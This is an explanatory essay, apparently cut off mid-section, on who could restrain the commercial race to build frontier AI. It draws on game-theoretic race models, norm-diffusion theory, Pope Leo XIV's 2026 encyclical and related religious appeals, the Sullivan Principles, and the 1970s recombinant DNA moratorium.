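# Who Could Restrain the Commercial Race to Build Advanced AI: Moral Leaders, Coalitions and Precedents

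## What restraint means and why competition makes it hard

Restraint, in the politics of technology, means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development or use of a technology that is feasible and that someone wants to pursue. A machine that engineers cannot build, or that nobody would pay for, needs no restraining. In 2026 several prominent people asked for restraint in artificial intelligence (AI). Pope Leo XIV did so in an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching. In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced their support. Pacing means keeping the growth of AI capability slow enough for safety work and public oversight to keep up. The frontier consists of the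 most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which only a handful of companies build, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Agreeing that slower AI development would be better does not by itself slow it down. Amodei controls only one company, the pope does not control any, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival.

### Degrees of restraint

People who ask for restraint can mean different things. The mildest demand is a slower pace, with companies building no faster than safety work advances. A stricter one lets developers train or release a model only under certain conditions, such as approval by outside testers or a limit on the computing power used in training. A moratorium is an agreed temporary stop, usually until a stated condition is met, while a ban has no end date. Someone who wants outside testing may well oppose a ban, so even a large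 group of people who support "slowing AI" can disagree considerably about what should be done.

The milder demands are easier to agree to but not much easier to enforce. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments need largely the same tools to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, because in every case they must know where the AI chips are and what is running on them. His scheme focuses on training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors have some hope of detecting training but will struggle to detect models being run. Rival states would also need a way to verify that the other side is keeping its promise without having to trust its word. Rules based on legal liability or companies' own reports require less verification but provide less assurance.

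### Moral authority and levers

Moral authority is the ability to get others to trust and follow one's judgment of what is right, without the power to force them. It usually comes from office, expertise, personal sacrifice or having nothing to gain. A pope speaks from an office that will outlast him. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) gives examples of the other sources. Ecologists used their expertise to persuade Mediterranean governments to set up new agencies for cleaning the sea, and to staff them with like-minded ecologists. Suffragettes went on hunger strike, a sacrifice few opportunists would make. A state can have moral standing too. When South Africa under Nelson Mandela backed a ban on land mines, its decision carried great weight with other African governments.

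In AI, these sources often don't occur together. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them, so they have a commercial interest in the models.

A lever is a means of turning an appeal into a constraint. Legislators can pass a law or vote down a budget. Employees can refuse to work on a project, customers can boycott a product, and investors can make their money conditional on a change of course. Governments can sign a treaty that binds firms in several countries. People with moral authority seldom hold a lever themselves, so they have to persuade someone who does. A coalition, in which groups with different interests act together on one shared demand, is useful largely because its members hold different levers.

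### A race between two companies

A simple game shows when an appeal alone can work. Two companies each decide whether to pace or to race, without seeing the other's choice. If both pace, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, since they still earn money but run a higher risk of a disaster that ruins them both. A company that paces while the other races gets 0. Whether an appeal alone can work then depends on what a company gets by racing while the other paces.

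| One company's payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

Suppose first that a company earns 3 by racing while its rival paces. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing earns it 4p on average, and racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is therefore worthwhile when p is at least 2/3. Mutual pacing is stable, because a company that breaks away drops from 4 to 3. Mutual racing is also stable, because a company that slows down alone drops from 2 to 0. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets p at 1/2, will race even though it would prefer that both pace. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

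Each company will pace its development only if it is confident that the other will too, and that the other has the same confidence in it. This confidence is all they lack to reach the better outcome. To get it, they need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Private assurances are a poor way to create common knowledge. A public statement from a source both companies trust can create it, because each company hears the statement and knows that the other heard it too. Moral authority can be enough in this situation, and the letter that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026 was partly an attempt to create such common knowledge.

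If racing against a pacer instead earns 5, racing earns 2 + 3p on average, which exceeds 4p whatever p is. Even a company that is certain its rival will pace gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, so an appeal that only makes the companies trust each other fails.

A penalty on racing makes mutual pacing stable if it is above 1, because a company that breaks away to race then earns less than the 4 it would get by pacing. Pacing still requires some trust at that level. With a penalty of 1.5, a company will pace only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pace too. Above 2, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust no longer matters. But the penalty has to fall on both companies. If only one faces a penalty above 2, that company paces, its rival races, and it ends up with 0. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule for the whole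 industry and still oppose the same rule when it applies in only one country.

Losing its best engineers or shaming its directors can penalize a company for racing, just as a fine can. A moral appeal can therefore work in a second way, by increasing such penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for something similar. In it, a disaster hurts firms only by ending their profits, but they note that firms that also cared about the losses to society would find it easier to keep to a slow pace.

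### Which game the companies are in

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking, is a prisoner's dilemma. They start with a prisoner's dilemma between two states, in which a state gets a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before its lead turned into dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

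This result is weaker than it sounds, because on the revised numbers racing does as well as restraint if the other side is certain to hold back, and better otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only the order of the payoffs, but that order includes the tie, which gives neither side a reason to choose restraint. They do suggest that the risks may be worse than their table allows, which would break the tie in favour of restraint. Their case also depends heavily on a further argument, that no rival is certain to race and that racing by one state makes its rivals more likely to race.

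Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms face a chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the size of the risk, measured by the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

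If that hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain pacing permanently, because either can secure more by racing, whatever its rival does. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly in the lead that slows down against a rival that races regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep both firms racing.

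Faster safety progress and more patient firms widen the range in which pacing can hold. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate where real AI development falls on this scale, so people who agree about how companies behave can still disagree about whether an appeal could work, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

### Many players, hidden actions and repeated rounds

The two-company game leaves out a good deal, including the other companies. Suppose there are five, and a single racer is enough to spoil the outcome for the rest. In the version where racing against pacers yields 3, a company still needs to be two-thirds sure that all four rivals will pace. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must be about 90 per cent sure of each.

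Pacing is easier to sustain when the same two companies meet round after round, because each can pace for as long as the other does and race forever after a breach. Even if racing against a pacer yields 5, a breach then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so pacing holds if each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of racing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing, provided the risk is not so high that the threat stops being credible. The threat no longer deters a breach that could win the race outright.

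Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, a breach must stay hidden for at least five rounds to benefit whoever commits it. AI companies routinely run models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that, at middling levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag between building and deploying stays below a certain length. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would shorten the time a breach stays hidden, but they would not help at low risk, where pacing fails however short the lag is.

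Experimenters have put players into a race of this kind. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, two or more companies choose safe or unsafe development each round for nine rounds on average. The company with the most progress wins a prize of 100, but unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that two players who always play safe earn 59 each, while two who never do earn 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping the final loss. Both therefore do better by playing safe once the risk of that loss passes about 13 per cent, even though unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

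The paper finds that players turn to unsafe development when they fall behind. The trailing firm is also the harder one to restrain in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, where it races until it draws level, while the leader waits if it is willing to give up its lead.

### Whether waiting is worth it

The best argument for waiting is that some steps cannot be undone. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, in which scaling up a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, in which the effects emerge over time. Going slowly makes it possible to stop if bad news arrives. Suppose a launch is worth 10 if the technology proves safe and −20 if it proves harmful. Waiting a year would reveal which it is but reduce the benefit to 9. Waiting is then better unless the chance of safety is above about 95 per cent. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend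 an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows or wants. Waiting also gives safety researchers time to reduce the harm. Barnett adds that the option to stop can expire, because better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given capability, by between 3 and 60 times a year on the estimates he cites.

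But delay also has disadvantages, and they may be large. If the year's wait in the example halved the benefit to 5, launching at once would be right at any probability of 80 per cent or more, and if nobody learned anything during the wait, it would be pure loss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, report its defenders' arguments that delay would postpone cures and economic growth, and that research on making AI safe may itself need more capable models to study. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in a version of their paper dated June 2026, called the 2023 open letter for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from continued scaling and it had not caused significant harm. Their model also includes only one firm, with no competitors. If rivals do not wait, a firm that pauses loses its lead as well as the year, and in American debates this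 objection usually takes the form of a claim that China will not slow down.

### When campaigns win

Companies sometimes do accept limits they once fought, and two older theories help explain when. Finnemore and Sikkink studied norms, standards of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, and found that successful ones pass through three stages. First, campaigners try to persuade governments one at a time. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as others join to protect their reputation or because they want to belong. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have joined. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over twenty states, about a third of those that then existed, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years.

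It also matters which states join. A critical state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain, for example, both made land mines, and both came to support the treaty against them in 1997. By this test, a hundred governments with no frontier AI developer in their countries would count for less than the few that have one. The evidence favours norms that make clear demands and protect innocent people from bodily harm, especially when the chain from cause to injury is short. A warning about future superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, does poorly on that last point. The theory's proponents acknowledge that they cannot say in advance when a norm will tip. The theory is also about states, and companies in a race may care less than states do about belonging.

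*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that a large group with a common interest will not automatically act on it, because each member gains from success whether or not they helped. Small groups are more likely to act because each member has more at stake. For example, a rule might be worth 10 dollars to each of 300 million people and cost five companies 200 million dollars each. The public would gain 3 billion dollars and the companies would lose 1 billion, yet no citizen would have reason to put more than 10 dollars' worth of effort into supporting the rule, while each company could sensibly spend millions fighting it. When a few companies gain from going ahead and the losses are spread across the public, the organised side usually wants to go ahead.

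Olson's solution is compulsion or a private incentive to join. Unions and churches have an advantage because they already exist and their members joined for other reasons. His logic is less able to explain people like the suffragettes, who made heavy sacrifices for a benefit that every woman would share. Finnemore and Sikkink think such people are very hard to explain without altruism and conviction. That seems right for the few who start a campaign, but it hardly follows that millions will make sacrifices to join them.

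### Questions to ask of any case

These arguments suggest three questions to ask about any attempt at restraint. The first is who led it and what they stood to gain or lose. A company that asks for rules may be sincere and may also expect the rules to keep out smaller competitors. The second is how narrow the demand was. A campaign against one product or one kind of test gives opponents less to unite against and gives inspectors something definite to check. The third is what means of pressure turned the appeal into a constraint, and who controlled it.

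The setting also matters, including whether people could see the harm or had to take an expert's word for it, and whether the industry had a substitute to sell or was divided, so that some firms stood to profit from the restriction. It also matters whether the restraint bound rivals, including those abroad, and how long it lasted, since a pause that ended when the first competitor abandoned it is a different achievement from one that outlived the people who called for it.

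Famous cases are a biased sample for answering these questions. People remember the campaigns that won, and the ones that faded early left little for historians to study. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that many new norms never reach a tipping point. They note that many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's votes also organised a powerful campaign against alcohol, which failed to reach one. Even if scientists had led eight of the ten best-known successes, we could conclude little about the value of scientific leadership without knowing how many failures scientists also led. Famous cases also tend to involve technologies that were easy to give up, whereas a frontier AI company has far more to lose than most of the industries that accepted limits in the past.

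## Religious leaders and Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI

The best-known religious appeal for restraint in AI comes from Leo XIV, the first American pope. He signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican published it ten days later. Leo leads 1.4 billion Catholics but has no direct power over AI companies. Because he doesn't sell AI, critics cannot plausibly accuse him of wanting rules that would hurt a competitor.

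### What Leo asks for

In paragraph 106, Leo presents a slower pace as a form of responsible care and argues that AI needs law and oversight. In paragraph 107, he asks for politics that can slow things down. Both are needed because a company that slows down out of care cannot make its rivals do the same.

In paragraph 107, Leo also objects to "alignment", the AI industry's word for making a system pursue the goals and values that people intend. His objection is that a few people decide what those values are. It would stand even if the technical work succeeded completely, since a company could build a model that reliably followed a set of values and still have chosen those values for everyone else. Extra time for safety research would not resolve this objection if the same few people still made the decisions afterward. Amodei accepts at least part of it. According to the Arms Control Association's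 *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, he agrees that AI leaders such as himself should not decide the technology's future alone.

Leo writes in paragraph 110 that AI must be "disarmed", the word that made the headlines. He explained it in his launch address, which the Holy See Press Office published in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He admitted the word was strong and said he had chosen it to attract attention. To him, disarming AI means freeing it from "logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, which includes John XXIII's encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (1963), and said that AI, like nuclear energy, must serve everyone. The comparison is less helpful for enforcement, because inspectors can count warheads and watch engineers dismantle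 them, but nobody can inspect the logics Leo describes.

Leo does not ask for AI development to stop. He told the launch audience not to fear AI, and he described it as a building site on which people could do good work. The Korea Times, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026), described the encyclical as a call for "a slowdown of the technology", but paragraph 106 only commends slowness, without setting a speed limit or calling for a moratorium. Leo also says he does not offer technical answers, and he leaves others to decide how slow development should be, who would measure its pace and what should happen to a company that moved too fast.

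This makes the encyclical easy to agree with. A company that delays a model for a week of extra tests and one that cancels a model could both say they had followed Leo's advice.

### From the launch to the October meeting

Unusually, Leo presented the encyclical in person. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, also spoke at the event. Olah said that every AI developer works under incentives and constraints that can conflict with doing the right thing, so the world needs "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend" (PBS News, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto that ponders the future of humanity*). He also asked for informed critics who would tell AI companies when they were failing. His remarks imply that outsiders should not rely on the good intentions of AI companies, including his own.

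In the same month Leo set up a Vatican commission on AI. Angelus News reports in *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* that the commission was originally meant to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City and to examine the risks and benefits. After the encyclical appeared, people from many fields contacted the Vatican, and Leo now describes a wider effort of dialogue, study and investigation to make sure AI does not destroy humanity or leave it out of the conversation. The commission gives outsiders a place to bring their concerns, but it does not regulate anyone outside the Vatican.

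By September company heads were asking for a slower pace, and *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) notes that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the latest alarm. He returned to the risks on 28 September, on the flight home from a visit to France, when a reporter asked what countries, especially the United States and China, should do to prevent a catastrophe. President Donald Trump had called the idea of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo replied that he did not think the experts' concerns were "fake news" and that "we need to sit down and talk about" the problem. He said that he was not in panic mode and that he slept at night. He also warned against letting power, competition and the race to artificial general intelligence dictate how AI develops. His answer was cautious, because although he contradicted Trump on whether the danger was real, he proposed only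 discussion.

Leo was more specific on 30 October, when AI researchers met the Vatican commission in Rome. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, organised the meeting jointly with the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Leo told the participants that the ethical principles were already known. He said the most urgent task was to identify international institutions that could put them into practice (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026). He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people could examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

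The scientists at the meeting were blunter. *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as warning that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines and admit that success could well kill everyone on Earth. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said that with strong moral leadership the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path. Tegmark already has experts who share his view, but he lacks an ally whom people trust for reasons other than expertise and whose audience includes many who have never read a technical paper.

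Leo's clearest demand that day concerned weapons. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, reports that he urged governments to use a November conference in Geneva to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had made a similar request in August. Leo's demand has most of the features that Finnemore and Sikkink found in successful norms. The harm is bodily, the causal chain leading to it is short, and the request went to named governments with a date on which they could act. But the matter on which Leo has been most precise lies mostly outside the commercial race, because even a complete ban on these weapons would leave every company free to train larger models as fast as it liked.

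### Other churches and faiths

The Vatican had been working with technology companies for years before Leo's election. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a list of six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government were the first to sign. Representatives of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel and the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum, a Muslim organisation, joined in January 2023. The Archbishop of Canterbury, then Justin Welby, signed in April 2024, and religious leaders, including Buddhists and Hindus, added their support at a gathering in Hiroshima that July.

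Few statements on AI have support from so many traditions, but the Rome Call does not ask anyone to slow down, and it has no inspectors or penalties. In January 2023, the month the Jewish and Muslim representatives signed, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. This broke no promise, because Microsoft had never promised anything about pace. The Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu signatures are therefore not support for restraint in the strict sense. They show that leaders of these faiths can agree on principles for AI, and that the Vatican can bring them together.

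American evangelicals came closer to asking for restraint. In May 2025 two pastors, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to Trump. They wanted the country to develop AI tools quickly for curing diseases and solving practical problems, but they opposed autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Their demand was narrower than Leo's. They were also well placed to make it, since Moore had helped lead Trump's evangelical advisory group during the 2016 campaign and Rodriguez had prayed at his first inauguration.

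Two months later the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The letter may have influenced unrecorded conversations, but the administration's public policy continued to favour speed. Access to a decision maker is evidently not enough when he already has a firm view and advisers who share it. Evangelicals could still influence Congress. Some church groups have also backed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, alongside unions and campaigners.

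### What *Rerum Novarum* changed

At the launch Leo compared his task with that of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things") addressed the condition of factory workers in 1891. He signed his own encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. The comparison encourages supporters because industrial countries later limited working hours, protected children and recognised trade unions. If Leo XIII helped bring about those reforms, Leo XIV might help restrain AI.

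In 1891, Leo XIII rejected socialism and defended private property, but he also argued that employers owed workers a living wage, that workers had a right to form associations, and that the state should protect them from excessive labour. It was useful for a pope to say this because many Catholic employers and some bishops at the time regarded any workers' organisation as the first step to revolution.

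However, many of the first protections came before the encyclical. Britain restricted children's hours in textile mills in 1833 and sent inspectors to check. Switzerland limited the factory day to eleven hours in 1877. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and accident insurance in 1884, largely to draw workers away from the Social Democrats. Belgium is perhaps the most instructive case because it was a Catholic country with a Catholic government. Strikes and riots there in 1886 frightened the government into an inquiry, and a law restricting the labour of women and children followed in 1889, two years before the encyclical.

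Catholic activists, too, had been developing ideas about labour for decades before Leo XIII took them up and gave them his authority. Bishop Wilhelm von Ketteler of Mainz was writing about the plight of workers in the 1860s, and Cardinal Henry Manning helped to settle the London dock strike of 1889. Paul Misner's history *Social Catholicism in Europe* (1991) traces the movement back to the beginnings of industrialisation.

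That authority had practical effects. A priest who helped miners to organise could now quote the pope to a hostile bishop. Christian unions spread, beginning with a German miners' union in 1894, and French Catholic unions formed a national confederation in 1919. In the United States, the priest John Ryan used the encyclical's idea of a just wage to argue for a legal minimum. He helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913, passed twenty-two years after the encyclical.

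Historians are more doubtful that Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical created the Catholic political parties that later passed social laws. In *The Rise of Christian Democracy in Europe* (1996), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that these parties grew out of the Church's struggle with anticlerical liberals, especially over schools, and that the Church had not planned them. Consistent with his argument, Germany's Centre Party was founded in 1870 and Belgian Catholics had governed alone since 1884, both before the encyclical. War, mass strikes and the fear of revolution seem to have done much more than Leo XIII's writing to bring about the eight-hour day, which France adopted in 1919.

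*Rerum Novarum* is a real but modest precedent, because it strengthened people who already had power or were about to gain it. Workers could stop a factory by walking out, and as more of them gained the vote, they could also punish a government. A Catholic who accepted the pope's argument in 1900 could join a union the next day. It is much less clear what a Catholic who accepts *Magnifica Humanitas* should do, unless he or she works for an AI company or sits in a legislature. And if Barnett is right that better algorithms are eroding governments' ability to stop AI development, an encyclical that needs twenty years to work may take effect too late.

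### A minister who worked through investors

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister in Philadelphia, used a more direct method. He joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and that year supported an Episcopal Church shareholder resolution asking the company to leave South Africa. The resolution failed badly. In 1977 he tried something less ambitious and persuaded twelve American companies to accept a code of conduct for their South African operations. Under the code, known as the Sullivan Principles, they agreed to desegregate their workplaces, pay equally for equal work, train Black employees and promote them into management, and improve living conditions outside work.

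Much of this was against the spirit of apartheid. Companies had reasons beyond conscience to sign, because universities, pension funds and churches were under pressure to sell their shares in firms that did business in South Africa. Signatories reported on their conduct every year, and the consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded them, so investors could choose to keep shares only in companies with good grades. Sullivan could not fine anybody, but he had set a standard that companies could visibly fail, and other people penalized those that did. By the mid-1980s well over a hundred companies had signed. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and made a similar code compulsory for American firms with more than 25 employees in South Africa.

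The principles improved conditions for some workers but did not end apartheid. Anti-apartheid campaigners had complained from the start that a good grade gave a company an excuse to stay, pay taxes to the South African government and call itself a force for change. Sullivan came to share much of this view. He broadened the code in 1984 to require companies to oppose the apartheid laws themselves, and in 1985 he gave the government two years to dismantle the system. When the deadline passed in 1987, Black South Africans still had no vote in national elections and Nelson Mandela was still in prison. That June, Sullivan abandoned the principles as inadequate, told American companies to leave within nine months, and asked the United States to impose an embargo.

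Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999) that pressure to divest had little visible effect on the share prices of companies with South African business or on South Africa's own markets. A company can respond to embarrassment, or to the time its directors spend answering protesters, even if its share price does not move. But the finding makes it hard to believe that investors brought down apartheid by themselves. Strikes and resistance inside South Africa, foreign banks' refusal to renew loans in 1985, and government sanctions also put pressure on the regime.

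AI companies would be harder to move this way. South Africa was a small market for General Motors, and the company could sell its business there and keep making cars. A frontier developer that slows down holds back its main product. Investors also have less control than they had over the companies Sullivan dealt with, because the founders of Google and Meta hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else. Even so, Sullivan's method fills a gap in Leo's appeal. A religious leader could publish a short list of things a careful AI company does, and would have to specify what counts as failing. Independent auditors could then grade each company every year, and the leader could ask Catholic universities and pension funds to invest according to the grades.

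### Objections to the appeal

Some critics think Leo should not have spoken about AI. America Magazine (2026) reports that Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, mocked the encyclical on television, saying he had not known that "tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope". The Arms Control Association replies that Leo is a mathematician and that his Church runs more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools and other educational institutions, some of which study AI. This shows the Church can find people who understand the subject. A better answer is that Leo's main claims require little technical knowledge. Whether a few companies should choose values for everybody is a moral and political question, and engineers have no special standing to settle it.

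Competence is different from power, though. One supporter told The New York Times, in *To understand Pope Leo's efforts on AI, look at the man three seats away* (2026), that the Church was "finally an institution that's powerful enough" to stand up for the encyclical's ideas. The Church does have the power to reach people, and its schools can teach a generation to distrust AI companies, but it cannot inspect a data centre or withhold a licence.

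Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard builds AI products for the Catholic Church, made a different objection before the encyclical appeared. He told Religion News Service that a pope who called for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because AI is a geopolitical contest that will not pause. Leo did not call for a halt, so the objection only partly applies to him, but its point about geopolitics is still serious. Even in a stag hunt, a public appeal helps only if both sides listen to the person making it, and the Vatican has had no formal diplomatic relations with Beijing since the 1950s. Leo may be able to build trust between Catholic voters and a Western government, or perhaps between two American companies, but he is an unlikely go-between for Washington and Beijing.

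Leo also doesn't say who must do what. He condemns logics of domination and asks for politics that can slow things down, but he doesn't require any particular executive or minister to answer. This approach makes sense if companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Replacing a reckless chief executive with a scrupulous one would then change little, because the successor would face the same rivals and payoffs, so it is more accurate to criticize the structure than the person. But structures change only when particular people sign or vote for something, and Sullivan got further by asking named companies to take a list of specific steps. Leo can be specific too, as his request to the governments meeting in Geneva shows.

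That request also exposes a weakness in his reliance on international bodies. The Geneva conference belongs to a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a single government that wants to build autonomous weapons can block a ban. Leo might fairly reply that he already knows this, since he told the October meeting that effective institutions are missing. But the states that would have to create such institutions include those that expect to gain most from doing without them.

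The last objection concerns Olah's place on the platform. *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots*, published in The Contrarian, called his participation a "fundamentally hollow gesture" by a company that wanted to polish its image as the lesser evil. It noted that Anthropic had only recently dropped its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Olah did use the occasion to criticise his own industry's incentives, which is unusual for a publicity exercise. But such candour does a company little harm and may even help it recruit. The Vatican also gained something, because a pope who wants AI developers to listen has to talk to them. The exchange would look better if the Church had asked for a commitment in return, such as outside inspection or a public explanation whenever the company relaxed a safety promise. Breaking that commitment would then embarrass the company in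 front of the pope, which is at least a small penalty.

### Signs of an effect

Shortly before the encyclical appeared, Brookings suggested in *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* (2026) that Leo's views could broaden people's thinking about AI whether or not governments and businesses listened. The responses described so far fit that suggestion. People wrote to the Vatican, scientists travelled to meet the commission, and politicians had to answer questions about what the pope had said, but none of these responses is a law or a change in how a company trains its models.

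A change in company behaviour would also be difficult to trace to Leo. Angelus News reports that incidents involving unsupervised AI agents had intensified the debate about safety by September. A company that adds safeguards after such an incident has an obvious reason to do so even without the encyclical. Showing that Leo made a difference would require more specific evidence, such as a legislator who changed a vote and cited the encyclical as the reason, or a company that accepted a condition the Vatican had set.

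Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, is a useful comparison for how an encyclical affects Catholic opinion. *The Francis Effect* (Maibach et al., 2015) found that 35 per cent of American Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their views on global warming. Such answers are weak evidence, since people are poor judges of what changed their minds. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li et al., 2016) found that Americans who had heard of the encyclical were more politically divided over climate change than those who had not, and that conservative Catholics who knew of it tended to rate the pope as a less credible source on the subject. This does not prove that the encyclical caused the division, because people who follow the news closely tend to be more partisan anyway. But it suggests that when a pope and a party disagree, many believers side with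 the party. Trump has already described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy by his opponents, so American Catholics who support him may face the same choice.

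## Biologists who halted their own research

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked for a halt to experiments that they and their closest rivals wanted to run, whereas Leo XIV and Leon Sullivan asked other people to change what they did. The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. The halt held for seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. AI researchers who want a pause often cite the halt.

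### The experiment Paul Berg gave up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, studied SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents. His laboratory planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. In June 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that the laboratory then planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium *E. coli*, which would copy the viral genes. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that an escaped strain could spread a cancer-causing gene, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. He contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop.

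Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Mertz dropped the project, but Berg at first saw no real danger. His laboratory joined the two kinds of DNA that October, and he decided only in the winter not to put the result into living cells. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

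Berg's group lost its lead because of this restraint. In June 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA, but she sterilised the molecules she made with it instead of trying them in bacteria. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) then applied the technique to bacterial plasmids. By March 1973 they had *E. coli* copying the joined DNA. Later that year John Morrow, another of Berg's students, helped them do the same with frog DNA. Berg learned of it only afterwards and was upset. He had kept a tumour virus out of *E. coli* but had not slowed the technology, which put him in much the same position as a company that slows down alone while its rival races.

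### The letter and the meeting

Boyer described the new results at a conference in June 1973. Its two chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about the risks. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. Their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

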